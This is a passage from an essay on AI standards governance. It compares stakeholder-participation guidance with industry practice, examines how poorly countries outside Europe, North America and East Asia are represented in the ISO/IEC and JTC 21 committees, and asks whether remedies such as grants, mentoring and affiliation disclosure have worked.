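An organisation can also adopt a document and ignore the parts about participation. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared official advice with practice. They first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, such as the OECD and Amnesty International. These documents recommended involving stakeholders in order to:

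- share power over decisions
- understand the setting in which a system operates
- anticipate risks
- build understanding and trust
- let the public scrutinise the system

Kallina and colleagues then surveyed 130 people who worked on AI and interviewed ten of them. Companies mostly involved stakeholders for commercial reasons, such as making a product more valuable to customers or complying with rules. For example, a company might test a hiring program with the recruiters who will buy it but never speak to a job applicant. They concluded that existing practices largely failed to serve the aims of the guidance.

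The sample was not representative of the industry. The researchers recruited 99 of the 130 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Prolific could not filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers relied on related skills and screening questions. Still, the result is a warning for standards that tell companies to "consult stakeholders" without naming them. Because companies involve people partly to comply with rules, a binding requirement to consult job applicants might work better than voluntary guidance.

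Safety in use is the hardest effect to measure. None of these studies compared injuries, wrongful rejections or other harm under standards written with and without outsiders. Researchers could compare hospitals that adopt a logging standard early with similar hospitals that adopt it later. This would show whether the standard reduced harm, but not whether the nurses on the committee contributed to the reduction. To find that out, researchers would need to compare systems that followed a clause the nurses had added with similar systems that did not.

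It is also too early to make such a comparison for the European standards, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

### Countries with little or no presence

Countries outside Europe, North America and East Asia can join the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI through their national standards bodies. Formally, Rwanda could have as much say as the United States. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates how countries govern AI, uses participating membership of this subcommittee as one of its criteria.

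Membership is easy to check, but it does not show whether a country sends anyone or comments on drafts. The subcommittee usually meets in person for five days every six months, in a different place each time. Experts work online between meetings. The subcommittee's secretariat is American, and some of the Europeans Gornet interviewed had to join calls very late at night. In summer, 5 p.m. in New York is midnight in Nairobi.

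The number of documents is another obstacle. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a collection of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. A standards body with two people covering all digital technology could not read most of them, let alone comment. It might reasonably vote for a draft that larger countries support, and its vote would add legitimacy but no local knowledge.

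Some countries may end up following standards they cannot vote on. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe how EU rules spread elsewhere, partly because companies want to sell in Europe. They argue that frameworks such as the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles are gaining influence without most countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania taking part. Only European countries can vote on JTC 21's standards, although the working group Gornet studied also had experts from Canada and Israel.

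The African Union's 2024 AI strategy, to which dozens of experts from across Africa contributed, suggests what these countries might add. It treats environmental damage, including electronic waste and the water that data centres use, as one of four main kinds of risk. Another is harm to African values, such as the loss of local knowledge. The AI Act instead sorts systems by how dangerous their uses are. This is partly because the African strategy is mainly about development, while the Act regulates products. But an African expert on an international committee would be more likely to ask what happens to old hardware, or whether a safety test works in Hausa.

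The ISO 26000 study cannot show how much such requests achieve, because Balzarova and Castka sorted comments by stakeholder group and not by country. They left the relative influence of countries to later research. A repeat of their study on an AI standard could record both stakeholder group and country.

### Have the proposed remedies worked?

The usual proposals are to pay experts, train newcomers and publish affiliations. Gornet collected her interviewees' opinions of these but did not test whether the proposals work.

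Grants help some people attend. One recipient said the money from StandICT was modest but supported the work. Another expert complained that the grants were unstable and that reviewers sometimes rejected experienced applicants. A fair evaluation would compare applicants who just qualified with those who just missed out, and check a year later how many in each group were still active and how often drafters had accepted their comments. Without that comparison, evaluators could credit a grant scheme for people who would have attended anyway.

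Funding also won't help people take part if they have never heard of the committee. *Regulating AI Agents* lists lack of awareness and lack of resources among the reasons few academics and civil society groups take part in JTC 21.

Mentoring for newcomers would be easier to test. Some experts had an informal mentor when they joined, and several wanted national bodies to offer one to every newcomer. A national body with forty newcomers could give twenty of them, chosen at random, a mentor immediately and give the others a mentor six months later. If the first group spoke more often and stayed longer, that would be good evidence that mentoring increases participation. Researchers would still have to check the drafts to see whether mentoring also increased the newcomers' influence.

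JTC 21 has already tried a limited form of disclosing affiliations. Some working groups began asking experts to show their employer and country during meetings, and most now do so, according to one of Gornet's interviewees. Other experts, but not outsiders, can then notice when several objections come from one company, though consultants can still withhold their clients' names. Someone with access to the minutes could check whether coordinated objections became less common in each group after the change.

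The six-group structure of ISO 26000 is the closest thing to a remedy with published results. The groups' comments had similar success rates, which is encouraging. But Balzarova and Castka could not compare the structure with an ordinary committee, because ISO had not previously made such comments public. Industry also still sent the most comments.

When a remedy needs a committee's agreement, the people it would restrain can object. For example, some JTC 21 experts proposed recording the plenary meetings, but the committee rejected the idea by consensus.
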